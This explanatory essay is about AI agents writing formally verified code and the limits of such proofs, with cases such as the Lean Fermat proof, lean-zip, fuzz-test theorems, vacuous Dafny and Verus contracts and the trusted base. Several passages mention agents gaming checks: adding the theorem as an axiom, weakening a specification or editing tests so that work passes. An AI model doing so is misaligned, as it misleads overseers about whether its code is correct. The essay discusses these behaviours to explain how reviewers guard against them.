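The invoice function begins by adding up the prices on an order. In Lean, a person could specify the subtotal like this, with prices in cents:

```
def subtotal : List Nat → Nat
  | []            => 0
  | price :: rest => price + subtotal rest
```

The first line introduces `subtotal` as a function that turns a list of whole numbers into one whole number. (`Nat` is short for natural number, meaning 0, 1, 2 and so on.) The second line gives an empty list a subtotal of zero. The third line defines the subtotal of any other list as its first price plus the subtotal of the rest. For the three notebooks and the pen, the subtotal is 400 + 400 + 400 + 200 = 1,400.

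This definition is easy to check but clumsy to run, because the computer has to hold on to every price until it reaches the end of the list. An agent might therefore write a version that keeps a running sum, as a cash register does:

```
def fastSubtotal (running : Nat) : List Nat → Nat
  | []            => running
  | price :: rest => fastSubtotal (running + price) rest
```

The agent then has to prove this theorem:

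```
theorem fast_is_correct (prices : List Nat) :
    fastSubtotal 0 prices = subtotal prices
```

In plain words, the fast version, starting from zero, gives the same result as the obvious one for every list of prices. There are infinitely many lists, so no test suite could try them all, but a proof can cover them by *induction*. It is easiest to prove the slightly more general statement that the fast version, starting from any running sum r, returns r plus the subtotal.

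For an empty list, the fast version returns r. The subtotal is zero, and r plus zero is also r, so the rule holds.

Suppose the rule holds for some list, whatever the running sum r, and one more price p is added to the front. The fast version adds p to r and continues with the old list, so it returns (r + p) plus the old subtotal. That equals r plus (p + the old subtotal), and the part in brackets is by definition the longer list's subtotal. The rule therefore holds for the longer list too. Since it also holds for the empty list, it holds for lists of every length. Setting r to zero gives the theorem.

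Suppose the agent had added a line that returns zero for one particular €500 order. Random tests would almost certainly miss it. But the rule is false for that order, so no sequence of valid steps can complete the proof. A memorised answer would also prevent the proof from being completed, unless it happened to be right.

Lean's checker, called the *kernel*, checks proofs mechanically. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. The kernel computes the value's type and compares it with the statement, much as a compiler reports an error when a program uses text where it needs a number. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, such a kernel takes only a few thousand lines of code, few enough for people to audit completely.

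As the agent works on a proof, Lean shows it what remains to be proved and which facts it can use. If the proof is wrong, Lean rejects it and the agent has to try again, so its mistakes do no harm. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this kind of checking makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models.

When tests decide whether code is accepted, each retry gives a wrong program another chance to pass. A sound proof checker rejects every invalid proof, so an accepted program meets its specification however many attempts failed first. This holds only if the agent can't change the specification between attempts.

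It also matters who wrote the specification. If the accountant specifies that the discount comes off before tax, an agent that takes it off afterwards can't prove its function correct, because the specification requires €14.40 for the notebooks and the pen and the function returns €14.80. If the agent writes the specification from its own misreading, the checker will accept a proof that €14.80 is right.

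### Why the proof can go unread

The largest Lean proof so far shows how little of a proof people need to read. In 2026, dozens of Claude agents, working largely autonomously, wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading it at 400 lines an hour would take one person about 16 years of full-time work.

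Anthropic relied on three checks instead. First, Lean's kernel accepted the proof. Second, the proof used only Lean's three standard *axioms*, the assumptions that Lean users accept without proof. Without this check, an agent could add the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Third, a comparison tool confirmed that the agents had proved the statement already in Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics, and not an easier one with the same name.

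About 7 percent of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate, are left over from early groups of agents that lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Such leftovers would worry a reviewer of ordinary software, but here they can't make the proof wrong, although they do make it longer than necessary.

People had much more trouble checking the original proof. Andrew Wiles presented it in 1993, and two months into an intensive review, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed about a year to repair it.

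Anyone who distrusts a single kernel can check the proof with others too. Sutherland did this for the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that Lean's own kernel accepted all 175,187 modules of the proof, and that two independently written kernels accepted the full proof.

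Mathematicians had agreed on the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem long before the agents started work. A program's specification is usually longer, and often nobody has written it down.

### The old cost

Engineers proved programs correct long before agents existed, but few projects had the resources to do it. The usual example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. At that rate, a 100,000-line program would take about 230 person-years to verify, compared with a little over six weeks to read once.

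Other projects took less effort. Theorem's *lf-lean* gives a median of about 2,558 verified lines per person-year across landmark projects, though Theorem, a software verification company, has an interest in the comparison with AI. Even at the median rate, 100,000 lines would take about 39 person-years.

### A compression library

In February 2026, de Moura described an experiment by Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean. With minimal guidance, an agent running Claude rewrote zlib, a very widely used compression library, in Lean. The new version, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing test suite. The agent then proved a theorem that, with shorter names, looks like this:

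```
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 1024^3) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

The first line names the theorem and allows `data` to be any sequence of bytes and the compression level to be any level (higher levels usually make smaller files but take longer). The second requires the data to be smaller than 1,024³ bytes, or about 1.07 billion. The third is the claim that if you compress the data and then decompress the result, the program finishes without an error (`.ok`) and returns exactly the original data.

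A compression fault that corrupts one file in a billion is hard to find by testing. The theorem rules out any such fault in lean-zip's code for data below the size limit. The limit comes from the way the agent built its proof, not from compression itself, and de Moura expects that a person would have removed it.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the compressed data is smaller than the original or that other zlib programs can read it. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the equation if the decompressor did the same. The evidence for both properties is still zlib's test suite. The theorem also covers only the code written in Lean. A blogger, kirancodes, later fuzzed lean-zip and found a memory fault in the runtime software that Lean programs depend on.

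De Moura had not expected a general-purpose model to manage this yet. He notes that zlib is an easy case in some respects because it does one thing at a time and has a clear published standard.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with Theorem that proved security properties of 123 existing open-source libraries in their compiled form. Rewriting a library in Lean, by contrast, produces a new program that users have to adopt. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used software.

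A fuzz test for a library is a short program that accepts any sequence of bytes and passes it to one part of the library, such as the part that reads a document. These programs already define what should happen, so Anthropic and Theorem could turn each one into a theorem by extending the claim from the inputs tried to every input.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for each of 239 tests that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, failed assertion or memory-safety error. A memory-safety error means reading or writing memory that the program shouldn't touch, which attackers can often exploit. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, another proof language, and Rocq's kernel checked them, in work that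 took a few weeks.

The proofs are enormous, and Smith (2026) gives the total in the headline, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that a compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. This ratio is even higher than seL4's, although an instruction usually does less than a line of C. AI can now produce proofs easily enough that the ratio hardly matters.

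Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Failed proofs are a good way to find bugs. To prove that a program never writes past the end of a block of memory, for example, an agent must show at each write that the position is within the block. If it can't, either the proof needs another idea or some input pushes the position too far. The agent can try to construct that input. One of the bugs was a memory fault of this general kind in libexpat, a library that reads XML documents.

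Since Claude repaired code along the way, some of the proofs presumably apply to a corrected library and not to the version people have installed. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications that Claude could not prove, and has invited others to check the work.

The theorems apply to a simplified computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves. It runs one self-contained program that does one thing at a time. OpenNET lists faults that the theorems don't cover, including those that arise when several parts of a program run at once, when a program loads other libraries as it starts, or when the hardware malfunctions. The same library may also have bugs in code that the 239 tests don't reach.

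"Exits normally" is also a much weaker property than "gives the right answer". An invoice program that returned €14.80 for every order could satisfy it. Like fuzzing, these proofs are valuable for security but do little to show whether a new program does what its users asked for. In the same project, Claude went further with one piece of software, the Linux kernel's version of zlib, and proved that it follows the format's published standard.

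### Proofs about compiled code

A proof about source code may not hold for the compiled program if the compiler makes a mistake, as Claude's C compiler sometimes did. A proof about the processor's instructions doesn't depend on the compiler, which is an advantage for anyone who can't read a program. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this independence as a reason to verify compiled programs. The method also works for any programming language. Zellic and V12 proved the behaviour of a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V processors but much more common.

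Google DeepMind has applied the approach to more demanding properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified libsignal, the software behind the encrypted messaging service Signal. The properties they proved include forward secrecy, which means someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become secure again after an attacker has had temporary access.

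Agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for this, and the kernel checked them. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a formal description of the processor's instructions. Reading those lines at 400 an hour would take 65 hours. They are harder to read than ordinary code, but the processor description can be reused for other programs.

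### Specifications short enough to read

If the specification is as long and intricate as the program, proving that they match doesn't reduce the reading, because reviewers have to read the specification instead of the code. There are at least two ways to avoid this.

One approach is to use a slow, obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one, as in the subtotal example. De Moura recommends that a person and a model write the simple version together, after which the model writes an efficient version and proves the two equivalent. This saves little reading for a subtotal, where both versions have three lines, but much more when the fast version uses complicated shortcuts. The division bug in Claude's C compiler came from such a shortcut, while the specification for that operation is just "divide by 3 and drop the remainder". Morrison's project uses this approach for a faster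 version of lean-zip. When de Moura wrote about it, the agent was still working on the proof that the faster version matches the one it had already verified.

An existing program can also serve as the specification. For a rewrite like Bun's, the proof would have to show that the Rust version behaves exactly like the old one. Nobody would have to write that behaviour down, but the new version would have to reproduce the old one's bugs.

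The other way is to write one specification for a whole class of tasks. Theorem tried this by having models translate the 1,276 statements of *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof, from Rocq to Lean. It built a tool that reads any Rocq source and generates the theorem that a correct translation has to satisfy, because defining a correct translation separately for each statement would have been slow. People need to review the tool only once, however many statements it handles.

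An agent translates each Rocq statement into Lean. Another tool converts the translation back into Rocq, and the agent proves that the result is equivalent to the original. A grader checks that the proof is valid, proves the required theorem and adds no unsupported assumptions. If any check fails, the agent tries again.

The hard part was defining "equivalent". Theorem started from a standard definition, by which two things are equivalent if you can convert each into the other and back without losing anything. This works for data but is far too loose for statements, because it makes all true statements equivalent. If the compiler was in fact correct, an agent could have translated "this compiler is correct" as "1 = 1" and still proved the two equivalent. Theorem therefore also required the parts of each statement to correspond to the parts of its translation. An error in a shared definition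 like this would affect all 1,276 translations, so the definition deserves more careful reading than any single translation.

Models completed 1,237 of the translations, or 97 percent, without human help. The other 39 included six very difficult statements that blocked the rest. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and models then finished the other 33. Theorem estimates that the proofs alone would have taken a person two and a half years, though nobody has done the task by hand to compare.

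Most statements depend on earlier ones, and models never succeeded when they attempted more than nine dependencies at once. They did much better when Theorem gave them the earlier translations, already proved, and asked for one new statement at a time. The same approach could help with a large program. If two files each subtract the customer's discount, and each file's specification precisely states the amounts it receives and returns, the two specifications will be incompatible, and an agent can't prove that the invoice total is right.

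The method suits tasks in which code is correct if it behaves as before, such as translating a program, speeding it up or reorganising its code. Theorem argues that many new features are also transformations of existing ones, so their specifications would be easy to derive. That may be true of a faster search function, but it is hard to see how existing code would determine what an invoice program should do with a discount larger than the order.

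### How often models succeed

In benchmarks of verified code generation, a model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested models on 423 such tasks in Lean. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0 percent of them when run as an agent that could search Mathlib for useful theorems, with a limit of 50 model calls. This result dates from May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

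Models did far better as agents than under the benchmark's original, simpler procedure, and they kept improving as Yao allowed them more calls. When Yao split the work among several agents that explored different approaches, they solved a wider range of moderately difficult tasks at lower cost, but a single agent working without interruption did better on the hardest ones.

A score of 95 percent means that the model failed to produce a valid proof for the other 5 percent of tasks, not that 5 percent of the resulting programs are faulty. The user knows when a proof is missing and that she has nothing to rely on. When a test suite passes a faulty program, she gets no such warning.

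The score also doesn't mean that a model could verify 95 percent of real software. Yao considers the benchmark nearly saturated and calls for harder ones drawn from modern code. The benchmark supplies the specification for each task, so it doesn't measure whether a model can work out what a program is supposed to do.

### Software that lacks a usable specification

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specification has become the bottleneck as proofs have become easier to produce. Both work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services. In their example, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formally describe one of Anthropic's software packages, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but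 they deny that it shows the code is correct. The proofs are about the model's formal description of the package, which may differ from the package itself, and they cover only the properties stated in that description.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about proofs but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. When a program carries that label, it helps to ask which property the proof establishes and which version of the program it covers.

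Compression formats and encryption protocols are good candidates for machine-checked proofs because experts have already written down what they must do. Access rules are good candidates too, and Amazon used Lean to verify Cedar, its software for deciding who may do what. Databases are harder. De Moura wants proofs that a crash in the middle of a write can't corrupt stored data, which require a formal account of what can happen in a crash.

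For much everyday software, no such definition exists. It is hard to imagine a theorem that captures whether a photo editor's menus make sense or whether a word processor's pages look right. A proof about an invoicing system that collects payments would have to assume that the bank's software behaves as documented. Some specifications also depend on contested choices. De Moura mentions medical devices and voting systems, where people may disagree about what "correct" means.

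The discount taken off after tax is what Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls a logic bug, where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the kind of failure that automated tools detect. A proof can exclude one only after someone has written the rule down. If the formal specification of the fast key-value store had also not required it to keep its data, the agent could have supplied a valid proof as well.

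An accountant who knows the tax rules probably can't read Lean, so someone else has to translate the rules into it, and a mistake in the translation would carry over into the program. A model can explain the formal version to her in ordinary language, but if the same model wrote that version, the explanation may repeat its misreading. It is safer to make the specification a program she can run. She can enter the notebooks and the pen, check whether the answer is €14.40, and then try an oversized discount.

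In a similar large-scale project at Anthropic, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard version, behaves. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and CPython. The results matched 99.95 percent of the time, and the mismatches were known edge cases. If the proof is sound, a mismatch points to a mistake in the description rather than in the interpreter's code, so researchers can correct the description without reading the code.

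## Audits of programs that carry proofs

People can attack a program that has a machine-checked proof just as they would any other software. In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent try to break lean-zip, the library whose proof shows that decompressing compressed data returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the attempt.

Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, because the agent might give up early if it learned that the code was verified. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on the parts of lean-zip that compress, decompress and unpack files, completing 105,823,818 runs. It also wrote 48 attack files based on known weaknesses in zlib.

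The agent found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory and files for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime asks for 24 + n bytes of memory, because it needs 24 for its own records. It keeps this size as a 64-bit number, which starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴, as a car's odometer does after its highest reading. A malicious ZIP file of only 156 bytes can claim to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes:

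```
size needed:     24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23
size requested:  23 bytes
```

The runtime's records alone take up more than 23 bytes, so any data it then reads from the file goes outside the memory it allocated. Every version of Lean up to then had this bug.

The agent also crashed the part of lean-zip that unpacks archives, about which nobody had proved anything. An archive records the size of each file inside it, and lean-zip used that figure without comparing it with the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive that recorded its contents as several billion gigabytes made the program run out of memory. The standard unzip program handles such an archive without trouble.

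The compression theorem probably explains only part of the clean result for the rest of lean-zip. The theorem doesn't cover memory faults, and Lean prevents most of these in any program written in it. The agent, which had no information about the proofs, called the code one of the most memory-safe code bases it had analysed and attributed this to Lean's type system. The fuzzers were looking for crashes and memory faults, so they could have missed a file that decompressed to the wrong contents.

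### CompCert and parts without proofs

A 2011 study by Yang and colleagues gives better evidence about wrong results. It introduced the fuzzer Csmith and used it to test C compilers, including CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as its source code requires. In the other compilers, they found many miscompilations in the middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. They found none in CompCert's middle stages after about six years of processor time. They did find some in its front end, which first reads the C code and had no proof at the time.

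They also found that CompCert sometimes produced a PowerPC instruction containing a number too large to fit. The proof could not have caught the mistake because it relied on CompCert's formal description of the processor, which left out the limit. The assembler rejected the instruction, so the user got an error rather than a faulty program.

A verified program can still fail if part of it has no proof, if something the proof relies on is wrong, or if the specification doesn't capture what people want. Missing proofs should be the easiest of these problems to find, since a tool can list which parts of a program have theorems, but people may rely on the project's own summary instead. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) criticises Cryspen's verified library for ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. It claims that Cryspen told the proof tool to accept one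 module without checking its proof, while a status document listed the module as verified.

The formal specification for that module had also described a different calculation from the official standard since its first version in August 2024. A completed proof would have compared the code with that specification, so skipping the proof may have hidden the mistake. This account is one side of a dispute, and Cryspen has published a response.

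### The trusted base

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold: the checker, compiler, runtime, hardware and stated assumptions. Lean's runtime was part of lean-zip's trusted base, so the proof did not protect against the memory fault.

The security company Trail of Bits found another problem of this kind in a Lean function that extracts part of a text, and describes it in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Proofs use the function's logical definition, but the processor runs separate compiled code. For a one-byte piece starting at an extremely large position, the logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original text.

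Lean also lets a user prove a statement by running compiled code and accepting the answer as an axiom. The researchers could use this feature to prove that a piece of text was both empty and not empty. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so they could then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

Lean's kernel worked correctly, but the proof relied on a false assumption. Listing the proof's axioms reveals the extra one, so the axiom check that Anthropic used on its 13-million-line proof would have exposed the fake. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch within five days.

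However, checking the axioms isn't enough for someone who uses a verified program. A theorem about a program that cuts up text could be valid and use only the standard axioms, but rest on the logical definition, while the compiled code that the user runs could return something else. This mismatch appeared only at extremely large positions, but a similar one at ordinary positions would matter a great deal.

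Proof tools contain bugs too. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, recounts how researchers used Csmith to find 50 bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs. Donaldson's group also tested commercial tools that check whether a hardware design matches its description in code. By generating designs whose behaviour they knew in advance, they got some of these tools to "prove" false statements.

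Donaldson isn't fully convinced that such bugs pose much danger in practice. That doubt may be justified for a person writing one honest proof, who is unlikely to hit a rare flaw. An agent that makes thousands of attempts has many more chances to hit one, and whatever the checker accepts counts as a success. Running a second, independently written checker is therefore more worthwhile for an agent's proof than for a person's.

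Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a more deliberate attack on the trusted base in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose someone changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. The password program's source code would look normal, but the change would be visible in the compiler's source code.

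To hide it, the attacker makes a second change to the compiler. Whenever the compiler detects that it is compiling a new version of itself, it inserts both changes into the result. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes the changes from the source code. The source code of both programs is now clean, so reading every line of it would reveal nothing, but compiling the clean compiler source with the corrupted compiler produces another corrupted compiler.

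A proof about source code doesn't protect against a compiler that inserts malicious code. Proofs about compiled programs, such as Anthropic's, don't rely on the compiler. Keles still considers their trusted base huge, since it includes formal descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a program. Thompson also warned that an attacker could hide malicious code below the compiler, even in the processor's built-in code.

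### Specifications that demand too little

A checker also can't tell whether a theorem is worth proving. Suppose someone asks an agent for a function that sorts a list, and specifies only that the result must be in order:

```
def sort (items : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_is_sorted (items : List Nat) :
    Sorted (sort items)
```

This `sort` returns an empty list for every input. An empty list satisfies the specification, just as it satisfies Maaz and colleagues' first rule for testing a sort function, so Lean will accept a proof of the theorem.

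A *vacuous proof* is a valid proof of a statement so weak that it tells us nothing useful about the program. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, studied how much a high rate of accepted proofs can conceal. They used Dafny, a language in which each function can have a contract. The *precondition* states what the function may assume about its input, and the *postcondition* states what must be true of its output. Dafny tries to prove automatically that the code meets the contract. Without a postcondition, it still checks, for example, that the function finishes, but not that its answer is right.

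The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 solve the 164 short problems of the HumanEval benchmark ten times each, using a method and prompt from an earlier paper. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1 percent, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so acceptance did not show that their results were correct. Only 1,270 of the 1,640 programs passed an extended test suite, which means that at least 355 of the accepted programs failed it.

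The prompt may well explain the missing postconditions. Its worked example had none, and it listed expected results in statements that Dafny assumes to be true during the proof and checks only when the program runs. For the invoice function, Dafny would have assumed, without proving it, that the notebooks and the pen come to €14.40. Vempaty and colleagues don't blame the earlier method, and their experiment can't separate the prompt's influence from the model's own tendencies. The 99.1 percent figure accurately counts the programs that Dafny accepted, whether or not they were proved to do their task.

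Vempaty and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure:

- The verifier rejects the proof.
- The verifier accepts it, but the proof has no link to the specification.
- The proof is linked to the specification, but the specification doesn't capture what the user wanted.

An automatic check for a missing link tests whether any postcondition mentions a rule from a separate specification file. Only 1.9 percent of the accepted programs passed. The check takes less than a hundredth of a second, but it is crude. It rejects a good postcondition written directly into the function, and it accepts a named rule that is always true. The 1.9 percent therefore does not estimate how many programs had a meaningful specification.

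The researchers' own system, VCG, enforces the check, so they can study specifications that are linked but inadequate. In their example, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result is not negative. Given 5, 3 and 7, the function can return 0 and still satisfy the specification. On two sets of programming problems in Rust, VCG produced 1,080 and 1,545 programs in which every part had an accepted proof linked to a specification. Of these, 11.5 and 14.8 percent, respectively, failed hidden tests. Inadequate specifications may not account for all of the failures, since some may have come from translating the programs into Rust or from mistakes in the tests.

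A program can also be right while its specification is useless. For one of the two sets, Vempaty and colleagues examined the contracts of the 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests. They turned each postcondition into a small program and checked whether it accepted known right answers and rejected known wrong ones. They also compared the preconditions with reference versions. Only 41 percent of the programs passed these checks. For most of the rest, the tests were apparently better evidence than the proof that the program was correct.

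*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found similar problems in contracts for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. It examined 13,716 files, covering 762 tasks, in which models had written the contracts. In one task, a function had to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The model's contract required the right length but did not require the list to come from the collection. Given a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the contract would allow the answer [9].

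Of the files that Verus accepted, 42.3 percent passed all three of the researchers' checks on the contract. The researchers checked whether the contract was trivially true, tested it on example inputs and outputs, and compared it with a reference contract. The share of good contracts may be higher, because the comparison relies on Verus to prove that the two contracts are equivalent, and Verus can fail to find a proof even when they are.

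### How to test a specification

An assumption that no input can meet is especially dangerous, because it makes everything that depends on it provable. Here is a theorem about the invoice function with two such assumptions:

```
theorem total_is_correct (order : Order)
    (a : order.discount ≤ order.price)
    (b : order.discount > order.price) :
    total order = correctTotal order
```

The lines marked `a` and `b` limit the theorem to orders whose discount is at most the price and also greater than the price. No such order exists, so there can be no counterexample, and an agent could prove the theorem even for a function that always returns zero. The conflict is easy to see here, but in a large program the two assumptions may be in different files.

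*Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) gives a less obvious example. The contract for a search function requires it to return a position strictly between two others. The program then searches a list containing 42 and 43, between position 0 and position 1. No whole number lies between 0 and 1, so the function cannot meet its contract, but a verifier that assumes it does can conclude that the item found is 45. Tools most commonly look for contradictory assumptions by trying to prove a contradiction at various points in the program. If they succeed at any point, every proof that relies on the same assumptions there is worthless.

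More simply, the person accepting the program can ask for an example that meets all the assumptions. If the agent can't supply an order that satisfies both `a` and `b`, the theorem probably covers nothing. One example isn't enough, because a theorem limited to empty orders would have one too. She should also pick some orders herself, including the order for the notebooks and the pen and one with an oversized discount, and ask whether the theorem covers each.

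If the specification is a program she can run, she can also try it on wrong answers. For the notebooks and the pen, it should accept €14.40 and reject €14.80 and €0. But examples can miss errors, as in ordinary testing. Of the accepted contracts that passed Wang and colleagues' example checks, Verus could prove only 63.2 percent equivalent to the reference.

Mutation testing can also check specifications. An auditor changes the program and has an agent try to prove that the changed version still meets the specification. If the agent can prove this of a sort function whose body has been replaced with "return an empty list", the specification is too weak. A break in the old proof shows much less, because proofs often depend on how the code is written and can break after a harmless change. It is better to have the agent look for a new proof, or for an input on which the changed program violates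 the specification.

As with test suites, mutation exposes specifications that are too loose but not ones that are mistaken. Comparing two specifications can reveal a mistaken one. Suppose an accountant and a programmer write one together while an agent independently writes another from the same request. A second agent then tries to prove that the two specifications always agree. If one puts the discount before tax and the other puts it after, the proof is impossible, because the notebooks and the pen total €14.40 under one and €14.80 under the other. The accountant can then decide which total is correct.

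The comparison can also show whether one specification is looser than the other. If one allows everything the other does and more, it may be missing a requirement, though either could be at fault. Wang and colleagues picked 61 of their 762 reference contracts to examine closely and found probable defects in 36. After they restored a missing requirement in one of these, 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had failed the comparison were equivalent to the corrected version.

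As with Knight and Leveson's programs, two people or models may misread the same request in the same way. Their specifications will then both be wrong, but the proof that they agree will still succeed.

### The dispute over what verification shows

Doubts about program proofs predate AI-generated code. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read its proof, explain it to one another and use the result in their own work. They thought program proofs were too long and tedious for anyone to do this, so they saw little reason to trust them.

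They also thought that programs changed too often for verification to be practical, because verifying a changed program might be as hard as verifying the original. "The discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification", they wrote in a passage that Donaldson quotes. The seL4 project later ran into this difficulty when adding one new feature to the microkernel required about a person-year of further verification.

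De Moura addresses the problem of unread proofs with a small kernel that people can audit. This is a good answer for the proof itself, but the kernel doesn't check whether the statement being proved is the right one. People still have to read and discuss the statement, much as De Millo and colleagues described.

AI would also greatly weaken the argument about change if it could repair a proof whenever the code changes. Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, then turned to fuzzing because it found more bugs that developers cared about. He thinks models are now good enough to make large proofs practical.

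Practitioners interviewed for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) described proof maintenance as an obstacle that researchers have neglected. At Amazon, small and seemingly unrelated edits have made Dafny reject code it had previously verified, and engineers on one verified system reported that such failures delayed releases. An agent could repair broken proofs overnight. But it might weaken the specification to get a proof working again, just as some agents edit tests, so it shouldn't have permission to change the specification.

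Keles argues that a claim that a program is verified is much harder to confirm than a bug report. Anyone can check a bug report by running the program on the reported input and seeing it fail. A claim of verification covers every input, and a mistake in any of the definitions behind it can invalidate the whole claim.

People used to rely partly on reputation. They assumed that the researchers behind CompCert and seL4 had not proved something trivial, because the work took years and other experts reviewed it and built on it. Keles points out that both still had bugs. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than those experts could examine. He wants every claim of formal verification to come with a list of what has been proved, what hasn't, and what the proof assumes.

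Donaldson and Keles disagree less than their articles' titles might suggest. Like Keles, Donaldson warns that a proof checker can't catch a mistake in the specification, and he recommends reviewing specifications carefully and fuzzing them. They differ more in what they expect. Donaldson's next project aims to verify the software that runs language models, where the right output has an unusually clear mathematical definition. Keles is more concerned with software closer to its users, where he thinks no single definition of correctness is possible.

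The amount of reading that a proof saves depends on the program. CompCert's compiler has about 6,000 lines, and the formal descriptions of the languages it works with have about 4,000, so reading only the descriptions would save a third of the work. Many people have an interest in getting the rules of C right, and one description can serve many projects. A company's invoice rules, however, may have only one or two readers who would notice a discount applied at the wrong point.

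## Case reports: software released without reading the implementation

Some developers already release software without reading its implementation, relying on a combination of checks. *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software* (Brooker, 2026) describes one such program in detail. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), spent about three hours on the program, and Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, worked on it for about a day. Brooker has not read any of the implementation, but he expects it to have the lowest bug density of any code he has written in 30 years as a professional.

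### A lock shared by two computers

The program is a *lock client*, which lets several computers agree on which of them may do a job. Suppose a shop runs its billing program on two computers in case one breaks down. Only one should send the invoices, or every customer will be billed twice. Whichever computer first records itself as the owner in a shared database holds the lock and does the job. A computer that crashes can't release the lock, so the lock is a *lease*, which expires after a set time.

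Expiry can lead two computers to act as if they hold the lock at the same time. The first computer might check that its lease is valid and then freeze for a minute. During that minute the lease runs out and the second computer takes over. The first then resumes as if it still held the lock.

Brooker's client offers two protections. The simpler one requires a computer to check its lease and then finish the work within a fixed period. The other gives each new lease holder a higher number, called a fence. If the first computer has number 7 and the second has number 8, the database rejects any later write that carries a 7, whatever the clocks show. Fences work only for data in that database. An email can't be rejected after it has been sent, so sending invoices still depends on the timing rule.

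Brooker designed the client's interface to make these requirements hard to overlook, because a billing program that ignores them can send every invoice twice even if the lock is flawless, and no proof about the lock would reveal the error.

The specification lists the properties the client must have, the assumptions it makes, the steps of the protocol, and how the two supported databases (Aurora DSQL and DynamoDB) should behave. Brooker uses "correct" to mean that the code matches this document.

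### Proofs, model checking and simulation

The client has two parts. A small core determines who holds the lock and never accesses a network or disk, and an outer part communicates with the databases. Both are in safe Rust, which prevents most memory errors.

The separation makes it practical to prove properties of the core. A tool called Aeneas translates the core's Rust code into Lean. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* warns that the subset of Rust Aeneas supports "has hard edges". Brooker's proofs establish, among other things, that the core never crashes because of an internal error and that its timing logic is right. They would fail if the core treated a lease as valid for a second too long. But they don't cover what happens when two computers act at the same time.

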